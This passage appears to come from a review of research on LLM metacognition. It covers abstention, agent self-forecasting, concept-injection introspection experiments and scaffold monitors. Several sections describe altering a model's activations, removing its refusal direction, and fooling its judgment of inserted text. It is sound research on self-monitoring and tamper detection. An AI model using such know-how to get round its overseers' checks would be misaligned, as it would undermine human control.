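Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but there are so few of these that it still has the best net score of any model, 67.

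The table also shows that Argon mostly skips questions it would have got wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, it was right on 48 of the 50 questions it attempted. If it skipped questions at random, it would be able to answer about 96% of all the questions correctly, but no model scores above 79%.

A comparison of two OpenAI models also suggests that models can partly tell when they are likely to be wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, compared with 92% for its predecessor, and slightly higher accuracy. If OpenAI had only made the model more reluctant to answer in general, it should have lost many right answers too. The newer model may know more, though, which could hide some of that loss.

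But a model can skip the right questions without examining its own knowledge. It may have learned that questions about obscure court cases are usually too hard and decline all of them, including the few it could answer. A researcher could test this by making the model answer every question it skipped. If its accuracy on these matches its accuracy on the questions it attempted, it was declining out of habit. If its accuracy is much lower, the researcher can compare skipped and attempted questions that other models get wrong equally often. A model that still does worse on the skipped ones is responding to something about its own knowledge, not just to the difficulty of the question.

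The researcher could also make every model skip the same number of questions. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) did something similar by letting each model answer only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. Accuracy improved more for models whose confidence was more informative about whether their answers were correct, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Unlike the hallucination rate, this comparison is not affected by how reluctant each model is to answer in general.

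Reluctance can vary even within one model. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, although its weights, and therefore its stored facts, are the same at both settings. Longer reasoning may sometimes turn a vague memory into an answer that looks good enough to give, but the published rates can't show whether this is the reason.

Agents with tools must also judge whether a tool would do better than they would. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to answer astronomy questions and could use a specialist model that was weaker than their own model. They rarely declined its help. They may have assumed that a specialist must be better, or they may never have tested their own answers against it. A server agent could make the same mistake with a diagnostic program that has a name that suggests expertise.

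### Forecasts before, during and after a task

In the study with the weak specialist, agents also predicted their own scores on long, specialized tasks. Their predictions were too high on average, but the error shrank when they received more information about the task.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied how such forecasts change as the work proceeds. They had agents attempt 100 programming tasks that required changes to an average of about four files each. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability of success. Before the attempt, it could read the task and the existing code. During the attempt, it also saw the first agent's steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change to the code. It could never run the code.

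| Average forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

After the attempt, all three forecasts were more than twice the actual success rate. Gemini's forecasts before starting were even worse, averaging 99%.

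Claude's forecasts dropped by 46 points during attempts that succeeded and by 38 during attempts that failed, so its falling confidence did not show that it could detect a failing attempt. An engineer who stopped the agent when its confidence fell would have stopped a slightly larger share of the successful attempts than of the failed ones. Unfinished work may simply look unpromising to a reader, even if it later succeeds.

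Seeing the finished work didn't help either. The AUROC fell for all three models, from between 0.53 and 0.64 before the attempt to between 0.51 and 0.58 afterwards, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution distracts the agent from the difficulty of the task. For example, one task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the exact name of the setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. After seeing the code, which didn't work, it raised its estimate to 82%.

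The researchers then told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. On a task involving a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave the change a 25% chance, and it failed.

Telling the agents to hunt for bugs reduced the ECE on average from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But it lowered GPT's forecasts by almost the same amount on successes (11 points) as on failures (12 points), so GPT became more pessimistic but hardly better at telling the two apart. Relabelling GPT's ordinary forecasts reduced the ECE to 0.01, even though their AUROC was only 0.58. Most of the relabelled forecasts were probably close to 35%, which makes GPT much like the agent that always reports 70%.

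Claude's and Gemini's forecasts fell more on failures than on successes, so looking for bugs may have revealed real problems, but both differences could be due to chance. The lesson from Wason's number game, that it helps to look for evidence against one's guess, may therefore apply to checking code, but this experiment is inconclusive.

Consulting several models would not have solved the problem, because they were overconfident about the same tasks. On 87% of the tasks, all three made the same prediction before the attempt about whether the agent would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

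These reviewers used the same model as the working agent but lacked its full experience of the task. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each agent instead judged its own work, with a complete record of its earlier actions. Eight models that accept images and text each controlled a body in simulated homes through 100 tasks. The easiest involved a single gesture, and the hardest combined several goals, such as cleaning a stain and then sitting down.

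At every step, the agent reported what it had achieved so far, whether its last action had made progress, and what it expected to achieve by the end. About half of the runs included a deliberate mishap, such as the agent dropping what it was carrying or a door failing to open. The agent received no error message, so it usually had to notice the mishap from the next image and the written description of its surroundings.

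The agents' forecasts of the final result improved as they worked, and their judgments afterwards were more accurate than their predictions beforehand. The programming agents did less well. One likely reason is that success at a household task is often visible. An agent can see whether a loaf of bread is on the floor, but a reviewer who can't run a program may not be able to tell whether it works. The household agents' newer models may also have helped.

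However, the agents became worse at judging their current progress. Late in a task, they overestimated how much they had done by 11 to 22 percentage points. An agent that reports having achieved nothing early on is usually right, but later it has to track which goals it has met and whether they are still met.

Many errors came from actions that did nothing useful. In a task that required eating bread, one agent picked up and ate an eggplant and was 96% confident that this was progress. Another agent dropped its bread and concluded from its empty hand that it had finished eating, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent was still as hungry as before. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly reported progress when it picked up a mop, but when it dropped the mop, it reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed.

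Such errors also affect the agent's expectations. Agents changed their forecast of the final result from one report to the next in only 12.5% of cases. When they changed it after wrongly reporting progress, the share of the task they expected to complete rose by 31 points on average, and forecast accuracy fell by 27 points. A server agent that mistakes a harmless restart for a repair could similarly become more optimistic when it should start looking for another cause.

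Still, the agents' confidence was informative. When they judged what they had achieved so far, the AUROC for seven of the eight models was between 0.71 and 0.93. These figures mix tasks of very different difficulty, so an agent could score well by being confident about easy tasks like waving and doubtful about hard ones like mopping. The AUROC range for the programming agents was much lower, partly because all their tasks were hard.

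Yang and colleagues therefore also calculated the AUROC within each run, where the task stays the same. GPT-6.1 Terra reached 0.95 for judgments of its progress so far, so its confidence distinguished its good judgments from its bad ones during a single task. It reached 0.82 for judgments of its latest action's effect, and every other model also scored lower on these than on judgments of its overall progress.

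When judging its latest action, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a within-run AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. After Yang and colleagues relabelled its confidence scores using its results on other tasks, all the scores fell into a single bin and its expected calibration error (ECE) dropped to 0.0003. The agent was then almost perfectly calibrated, but it still couldn't tell its good judgments from its bad ones.

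## Can a language model detect its own internal states?

Introspection means reporting one's own internal states by accessing them rather than inferring them from the input or from general knowledge. A model's rating of its own effort may or may not meet this standard. Asking a model about its thoughts isn't enough to test for introspection, because its training data contains many descriptions of people's thoughts, and it can write a convincing one without examining its own states.

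One way to test whether a model can detect its own internal states is to compare its predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. Van Duijn and colleagues report that the first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it had information its behaviour didn't reveal. This is called privileged access, which for a language model means that a self-report depends on internal states and could not be derived from the input alone.

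Other self-reports don't show privileged access. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives another example involving temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model could correctly identify the temperature used for a sentence it had just written, but so could a different model that read the same prompt and sentence. Comsa and Shanahan, who ran the original temperature test, don't think a lack of privileged access disqualifies a report as introspection. Their "lightweight" definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives such access less importance.

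### Concept injection

A more direct test is to change a model's internal state and see whether the model detects the change. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a method called concept injection.

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises it in dozens of successive layers. Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer just before the answer begins. He does the same with many other words and subtracts their average activations from those for bread. The result is a vector, v, that represents what distinguishes bread from the other words.

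In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject thoughts into its mind, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. On some trials he adds the vector while the model reads the question and writes its answer:

new activations = old activations + α × v.

The number α sets the strength of the injection. For example, if three of the activations are (2, 5, 1), the matching part of v is (1, 0, −1) and α is 2, the new activations are (4, 5, −1). A real model has thousands of activations for each piece of text. The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so the model can't detect the injection by reading the prompt.

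Researchers can score the model's answer separately for detection (whether it states that there is an injected thought) and naming (whether it correctly identifies what the thought is about). The detection rate is uninformative without the false-alarm rate, because a model that always answers yes would detect every injection.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injected concept and identified it, and only if it claimed detection before mentioning the word. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Neither model raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, so the underlying false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

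How the model fails depends on the strength of the injection. A weak injection usually goes unnoticed, while a very strong one dominates the answer, so that the model starts describing a speck of dust or produces gibberish. Some failures fall in between, as when the model responded to an injection of "ocean" with "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey tested whether the successes occurred only because injections make a model say yes to everything. The test injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and yes answers did not increase. Injections do bias some small models towards yes, however. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that injections into Llama-3.1-8B made yes more likely whatever the question was.

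Alternatively, the injected concept may make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought may just be a way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

Three of Lindsey's four criteria for introspective awareness are that a model's report of its internal state is accurate, that it is grounded, and that the state influences it internally. A report is grounded if a different internal state would have led to a different report. A model that says it is a transformer because it was trained to say so is accurate but not grounded. A model that works out its state by rereading its own strange answers doesn't meet the third criterion, because the influence isn't internal.

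The last criterion is metacognitive representation, which requires the model to recognize its own state before reporting it. Suppose an injection only makes the word "love" more likely, and the model answers "love" when asked what it is thinking about. The answer would be accurate, grounded and internal, but the model would have recognized nothing about itself before answering. Lindsey argues that asking whether there is an unexpected thought makes this shortcut harder, because the model has to turn an impulse to say "love" into the answer "yes". He acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence.

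Lindsey also tested whether Opus 4.1 could recognize words it had not meant to write, a use of introspection that matters more for agents. He put the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's answer, as if the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to. The model called the word an accident. But when he also injected "bread" into its activations from before that answer, it accepted the word as intentional. The model apparently used its earlier internal state as well as the text to judge what it had meant to say. A server agent with this ability might notice that somebody had inserted a command into its record, although the experiment also shows that altering the model's activations can fool it.

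### Noticing something without knowing what

Detecting an injected concept and naming it are largely separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4% and 54% of the injections, but it never named more than 14% correctly. Neither model raised a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

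When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Both models guessed common, concrete and pleasant things whatever concept was injected. If they had partial access to the injected thought, their wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer, such as "cake" for "bread".

The correct names may not come from introspection either, because injecting "bread" makes the model more likely to write "bread" in any context. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by stopping the injection when Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen gave the right word much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones, possibly because the injection takes time to outweigh the model's tendency to say "apple".

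They compare this with an account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people make up plausible explanations for what happened in their minds. For a server agent, an alarm that only means "something is unusual in here" could still be useful, but an engineer should ignore the agent's explanation of it.

The control questions weaken even the evidence for detection. At some layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At a layer and strength where it did distinguish the two, it still claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of its coherent answers, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes to the real question more often than to any of these, so a general willingness to agree does not seem to explain the whole result, but the margin depends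 heavily on the layer and the wording.

### From "no" to "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how detection works inside Gemma 3 27B, the model whose error detection was discussed earlier. They used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of a layer that break its activity into patterns called features, which researchers can often interpret.

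Researchers found two groups of features that affect whether a model reports an injected concept. "Gate" features push the model towards answering no. They are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger. "Evidence carrier" features sit in earlier layers and become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each responds to certain injection directions. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to an injection of "granite". When the evidence carriers suppress the gates enough, the model can answer yes.

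Macar and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the features. In runs with an injection, they reset the 200 strongest gate features to their values without one, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' low values from runs with an injection into runs without one, the model reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

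Resetting the gates had much less effect on naming. To measure naming by itself, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, including the claim to have detected a thought, and let the model fill in the concept. Its success rate fell from 57.7% to 46.2%, so detection and naming use mostly different circuits.

The circuit also involves more than a single direction that represents "yes". Macar and colleagues injected the difference between the vectors for two easily detected concepts, in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered detection. If the circuit relied on a single direction, reversing the sign of an injection that triggered detection should have stopped it from doing so.

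The models perform poorly partly because they are trained to deny having thoughts. Earlier research had found that a model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activations. When Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma, detection at a moderate injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If half of all trials contained an injection, about 90% of the altered model's reports of an injection would be correct. The altered model both detected the injection and named the concept on 24.1% of injection trials, up from 4.6% before the change.

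### Does the ability come from post-training?

Nobody deliberately trained Gemma or Claude to detect injected thoughts, so the ability is emergent in that sense. Macar and colleagues traced it to post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected.

To find the responsible stage, they used OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, did not produce the ability. It appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers then retrained the supervised version in several ways:

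| Further training of the supervised version | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 points |
| Imitation of the preferred answers only | −13.5 points |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 points |

A negative number means the model claimed an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. The preferred answers alone were not enough to produce the ability, so the contrast between good and bad answers seems to matter. The subject of the answers mattered less, since DPO on any one subject area produced at least some of the ability, though Macar and colleagues don't know why.

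But a base model, one without post-training, can do more than these results suggest. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of the related OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, made an injection into one of them, and asked which one they had altered. The model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, while guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. But its accuracy fell to 37.7% when they made the injection six layers later.

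Rubin and colleagues always made an injection, so their model never had to detect whether there was one, which is the task base models get wrong. A model may learn to use traces of an injection before post-training, with preference training mainly teaching it to answer "no" when there is nothing to report. This explanation fits both studies, though neither tested it directly. It also fits the gates, which promote "no" and whose characteristic pattern is much weaker in base Gemma. For now, the claim that introspection emerges in post-training holds for yes-or-no detection but not for locating a change.

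A model may also be able to locate an injected change without any wider access to its own workings, because the injection evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network by itself, and the model need only report that trace. Rubin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The classifier succeeded 98.3% of the time at an early point in training, when the model's own answers were still no better than chance, and 37.2% of the time even on an untrained network.

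Language models often fail to report changes to their internal states even when those changes can be detected in their activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5007. In the two models where Ferrara tuned the strength of the changes, a classifier reading the activations was right 75% and 95.8% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer on every trial that could be scored, but its confidence in that answer tended to be lower after a real change, with an AUROC of 0.647. For these models, reading the activations would be a better way to detect tampering than asking the model.

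### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that none of this establishes introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires both privileged access and second-order computation. The second condition means that the report must come from a computation that represents something about the model's own first-order, task-related representations. For example, "The database is at fault" is a first-order claim, while "My conclusion about the database was a guess" is second-order. This condition is stricter than the second-order model of confidence discussed earlier, in which a separate signal about the database would be enough.

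Some well-known results do not meet the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model labeled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, which suggested that it was consulting its own activations. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that saw only the input, represented by the numbers a model assigns to words before any processing, and it did as well as the model or better. When they based the labels on an arbitrary pattern in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

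The same problem affects a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models had to predict how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it. If a prompt asserts that the capital of France is Rome, for example, a classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" could predict the strength of the belief at least as well as the model could, perhaps because models hold more firmly to facts about frequently mentioned things.

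Binder and colleagues' self-prediction test may meet the first condition but doesn't meet the second. A model asked whether its answer to a question would be long could begin to compute the answer and estimate its length from that. An outsider couldn't do this, but the model would only be answering the question, without representing anything about how it answers.

Concept injection provides privileged access by design, since the text never changes. Singh and colleagues object that it confuses "somebody altered my activations" with "my current state is unusual." Both are true on every injection trial and false on every control trial, so a model that detects only irregularity would get a perfect score.

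They separated the two with a third kind of trial, in which they insisted in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept but did not alter its activations. When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Gemma 3 27B classified 48.5% of these manipulated prompts as injections, compared with 10.9% of the real injections and none of the control trials. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B also misclassified manipulated prompts as injections.

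The models could then choose a third answer, that the prompt had been manipulated. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers to one of the two wordings of the question.

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

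The model called real injections "injections" about as often as it called them "manipulated prompts". It missed more than half of the manipulated prompts, although any reader would notice the manipulation immediately. Still, it answered "injection" more than twice as often for real injections as for manipulated prompts, which doesn't quite fit a model that only detects irregularities. This is weak evidence that it can tell real injections from manipulated prompts, because the results varied a lot between concepts and the model performed close to chance with the other wording. All the models in this experiment are from 2025 or earlier.

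Failing the test doesn't prove that a model can't introspect. A person can notice feeling strange without knowing whether the cause is a drug or bad news. Singh and colleagues accept this, and also that passing wouldn't prove introspection, because a model might learn to recognize some signature of an injection. They conclude only that success in Lindsey's version of the test is not enough to show introspection.

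### Do the circuits answer the objection?

Macar and colleagues' circuit shows that detection is real and internal, since it depends on the model's activations, involves several stages, and isn't just a general bias towards answering yes. But a mechanism that only detects irregularities could have all of these properties. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule's reports could be accurate, grounded and internal, even though it has no concept of activations or of itself.

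The circuit in Gemma resembles an elaborate version of this rule. It has hundreds of thousands of small detectors instead of one threshold, and enough activity among them suppresses the answer "no". Many of the gates respond to text in which someone is about to give a negative answer, so they may be part of the model's ordinary mechanism for answering questions. The rule also weakens Lindsey's argument that a model must recognize an impulse before it can answer yes. If irregularity suppresses "no" directly, the answer can change without the model recognizing the impulse.

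Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, defend the stronger interpretation. They showed three smaller models a list of ten words, injected a concept at one word or at none, and asked for the position of the injection. On average, the models located 44% to 66% of the injections. They then looked for the responsible attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. One group, which they call gate heads, influences whether the model reports any position, and one or two router heads influence which position it reports.

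Zou and colleagues copied the gate heads' activity from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' activity from a run with an injection at another. The model named the router heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. When they reset the gate heads to their values without an injection, the model mostly answered "none", even though the router heads still supplied a position. They conclude that some intermediate step between the injection and the answer regulates whether the model reports the injection. They see irregularity detection as a possible first stage of introspection, not an alternative to it.

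This is good evidence of an intermediate step, but the step could still be first-order. A server's alarm system could also have one part that decides whether to send an alert and another that fills in the machine's name, without reflecting on itself.

Zou and colleagues also argue that their models don't respond to just any irregularity, because random vectors of the same size almost never produced a correct answer. The comparison is unfair, since they selected the 300 concepts that worked best from a large vocabulary but did not select the random vectors in this way. Rubin and colleagues' model, by contrast, must have located at least 79% of the random vectors it was given. Half of the trials used random vectors, so the model could not otherwise have reached 89.6% accuracy overall, even if it was right on all the other trials.

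Another of their controls is more relevant to the confusion that Singh and colleagues found. They replaced one of the ten words in the list with the word for the concept, without injecting anything, and the models rarely reported it. But a prompt that insists on an obsession with sushi is much stranger than another word in a list of unrelated words, and neither Zou and colleagues nor Macar and colleagues examined how their circuits respond to such a prompt.

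### A test that would decide

A convincing experiment would combine the three kinds of trial with the search for circuits. The behavioural tests would require a model to distinguish direct changes to its activations from manipulated prompts, even when both disturb its activations equally. The model should also recognize kinds of internal change that the researchers had not used to find the circuit, since otherwise it might only have learned to recognize the effects of one method.

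At the circuit level, researchers would look for a component that becomes active when the model's processing has gone wrong and stays inactive when only the text is odd. Switching the component off should stop the reports without making the model worse at its task. Switching it on when nothing is wrong should do more than change the model's report from "no" to "yes". If the component represents a fault in the model's own processing, other parts of the model should use that information, for example to lower the model's confidence or recheck its answer. Singh and colleagues suggest several of these requirements. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes another, that a self-report should share part of its computation with the decision it describes.

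Suppose researchers disturb the activations a server agent uses to interpret a log, but leave the log unchanged. The agent reports that its reading is unreliable and fetches a second log before restarting anything. The researchers then switch off a component that responds to the disturbance. The agent still diagnoses ordinary faults as well as before, but after a disturbance it restarts the wrong program without fetching a second log. When the activations are left alone and the log contains a bizarre message, the component stays inactive and the agent says that the log is odd. These results would be very hard to explain without second-order computation, although some would still object, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. If the component instead responded equally to the disturbance and the bizarre message, and affected only the agent's answer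 to the researchers' question, it would be more plausible that the model detects irregularity and has been trained to describe it in the first person.

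## Can added components supply what the model lacks?

Engineers can try to improve an agent's causal reasoning or self-monitoring without changing its language model, by adding a component such as a written plan for investigating faults or a second program that monitors the agent for signs of trouble. If the agent then improves, the component may be the cause, or the agent may just have done more computation. It is also debatable whether an ability can be emergent if people designed the parts that produce it.

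### A machine whose rule changes

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of component on a new version of the blicket detector, the machine that switches on when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. There are five objects, A to E, and at first the machine needs both A and B. After it has switched on a few times, the rule changes without notice. The agent can take up to 75 actions, such as placing or removing an object, and must then name the blickets and say whether the machine needs all of them or just one.

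Alderete and colleagues compared three agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simplest received only a task description, which mentioned both kinds of rule but not that the rule could change.

Another agent also receives a four-stage plan of inquiry: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses and verify the answer. At every step, the scaffold shows the agent its current stage, the goal of that stage, some guidelines and the stages it can move to next. The agent decides when to move on and can go back if the results are confusing.

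The most elaborate agent has the plan and four monitors. One monitor checks whether the agent is stuck and has never switched the machine on. The others check whether the order of the objects matters, whether the machine behaves randomly, and whether the rule has changed.

The rule-change monitor starts running after ten steps. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the last five messages, the current stage and a summary of the exploration. It rates from 0 to 10 how strongly the evidence suggests that a rule worked consistently and then stopped working. A score of 6 or more can trigger the monitor. If several monitors reach 6 at the same time, the one with the highest score fires, and one runner-up within a point of it may also fire.

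When the rule-change monitor fires, the scaffold adds a stage to the plan, with instructions to test the objects again and find the new rule. It also sends the agent a message that the rule appears to have changed. Each monitor can fire only once per attempt.

### What the plan and the monitors contributed

In the hardest version, the machine needs C, D and E together after the change. Each agent made 50 attempts.

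| Outcome | Model alone | With plan | With plan and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered before the change (always right) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Answered after the change without switching the machine on again (always wrong) | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Switched the machine on again and answered correctly | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Switched the machine on again but failed | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Right overall | 35 (70%) | 34 (68%) | 45 (90%) |

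Alderete and colleagues count an attempt as evidence of reasoning about the new rule only if the agent switched the machine on again. Accuracy on these attempts was 73.3% for the model alone, 93.9% with the plan, and 95.3% with both the plan and the monitors. The plan accounts for 94% of the gain (20.6 of 22.0 points). The monitors mainly reduced the number of times the agent answered too early, from 14 with the plan alone to 3.

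The 94% figure is less reliable than it looks. It comes from only 150 of the main series' 1,085 attempts, and the plan's effect is only just statistically significant (p = 0.038). The researchers also adopted this measure of accuracy after the fourth run, when they noticed how often agents answered too early.

The measure may also miss some reasoning errors. The rule-change monitor reacts when a rule stops working, so it can help only if the agent has already seen A and B fail. Unless the monitors often fired by mistake, some agents without them had probably also seen A and B fail but still answered "A and B". Ignoring that evidence is a reasoning error, but the measure leaves these attempts out.

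The components helped much less when the new rule was easy and C alone switched the machine on. Over 110 attempts each, the model alone was right 87.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% with the plan and 89.1% with the plan and monitors. The plan alone may have done harm, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Agents with the plan were twice as likely to answer too early after the change. Adding the monitors raised accuracy again, but the full system was hardly better than the model alone.

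In another version with an easy rule, the change came after the machine had switched on five times instead of three. The model alone was right in all 50 attempts and the full system in only 42. But the model usually answered before the rule changed. An agent can raise its accuracy this way, by investigating less, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model could adapt.

Neither component helped reliably with the other two difficulties. When the right objects switched the machine on only 70% of the time, the model alone and the model with the plan both scored 77%, and the full system scored 73%. The randomness monitor fired in 77% of these attempts, so the full system often detected the randomness but still scored no higher than the model alone. In a separate experiment where the order of the objects mattered, the model alone scored 20% and the full system scored 30%, a difference that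 could be due to chance.

Alderete and colleagues revised the puzzles and the components repeatedly, so they may have fitted the components to these particular puzzles. They reply that the same effort failed to produce gains on order and randomness. Tuning could still explain some of the gains that did occur. All four researchers work for Amigo AI, which has a production version of this architecture, so a replication by another group with a different model would be valuable.

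### Designed or emergent?

Alderete and colleagues write that the ability to revise hypotheses "emerges from the interaction" of the plan and the monitors. But people wrote the four monitors and the hypotheses they look for. The message that the rule appears to have changed gives the agent the most difficult insight in the puzzle. The monitors select one of four listed hypotheses, so the agent doesn't invent a new kind. Alderete and colleagues accept that they tested only this kind of selection.

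One can reply that the complete system does something that none of its parts does alone. A monitor only produces a score and a message, and the plan never mentions a changing rule. The model alone often misses the new rule, but the complete system finds it in 41 of 50 attempts. Human design doesn't rule out emergence either, since otherwise no engineered system could have an emergent ability. Miehling and colleagues also expect designers to provide the properties from which causal reasoning would emerge.

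The reply is right about design, but it doesn't fit these results. The model alone found the difficult new rule in 22 of 50 attempts. With the easy rule, it was right in 79 of the 81 attempts in which it switched the machine on again. The added components usefully made the model more reliable, but this isn't emergence in the system sense, because one part of the system, the model, already had the ability.

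Alderete and colleagues didn't test the monitors without the plan, so it is also unclear how much the interaction between the two matters. With the difficult rule, overall accuracy was 70% without either, 68% with the plan alone, and 90% with the full system. If the monitors alone would score 92%, the two effects simply add up (70 − 2 + 22 = 90). If the monitors alone would score 70%, the gain depends on combining them with the plan. The monitors add stages to a plan, so they can't work in quite the same way without one, but the scaffold could still send their messages.

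An even simpler comparison would add one sentence to the model's instructions, warning that the rule may change. If this worked equally well, the monitors would provide no more benefit than a hint.

Alderete and colleagues also report that the rule-change monitor fired before each of the full system's 132 successful adaptations. They conclude that its firing is necessary for adapting, but the model alone adapts without it. Continued testing after the rule change is a confounder, because it shows the agent that the old rule fails, which triggers the monitor, and also gives the agent more chances to find the new rule. Ablation, removing a component and measuring the difference, gives better evidence because it intervenes on the system.

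Alderete and colleagues propose a stronger test of emergence, which would give the agent memory that lasts from one puzzle to the next. After several puzzles with changing rules, the agent might begin to expect changes and detect them sooner, even with new objects. That expectation would then come from experience rather than from a designer's list.

### Turning confidence into action

Some components are designed to supply metacognition instead. Models can often predict their own errors to some extent, but they don't reliably act on these predictions. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* that nine models did not consistently reason for longer on questions where they were less confident. The researchers built a scaffold to help models act on their confidence.

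Claude Sonnet 4.6 first estimates its chance of solving a problem, then solves it and rates its confidence in the answer. A small classifier, trained on 100 other problems, uses both estimates to decide whether to accept the answer or have the model try again. On a new attempt, the model sees the earlier answers and the reasons for doubting them, but not the earlier reasoning, which might lead it to repeat a mistake. If there are several attempts, a final step chooses one of them.

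On 1,859 questions, the scaffold raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%. Always making four attempts and combining them gave 53.7% and cost almost twice as much.

But most of the benefit may come from the extra attempts rather than from using the model's confidence to decide when to retry. On a sample of 100 questions, the model scored 44.0% with one attempt and 47.0% with the scaffold. When Cao and colleagues made it retry at random, with the same average number of attempts, it scored 45.7%. The sample is far too small to distinguish 45.7% from 47.0%, so it is unclear how much the model's confidence contributed.

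Confidence was also a poor guide to which attempt to keep. It varied more than five times as much between questions as between attempts at the same question. Cao and colleagues therefore hide the confidence ratings from the step that chooses the final answer.

### A controller for long tasks

A long task involves more decisions than whether to try again. Suppose one copy of the server agent has a plausible diagnosis that depends on an unchecked log. The system could check the log, begin a new diagnosis or stop and report. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Meta-Reasoning Agent, a system from Meta that makes such decisions in a separate process.

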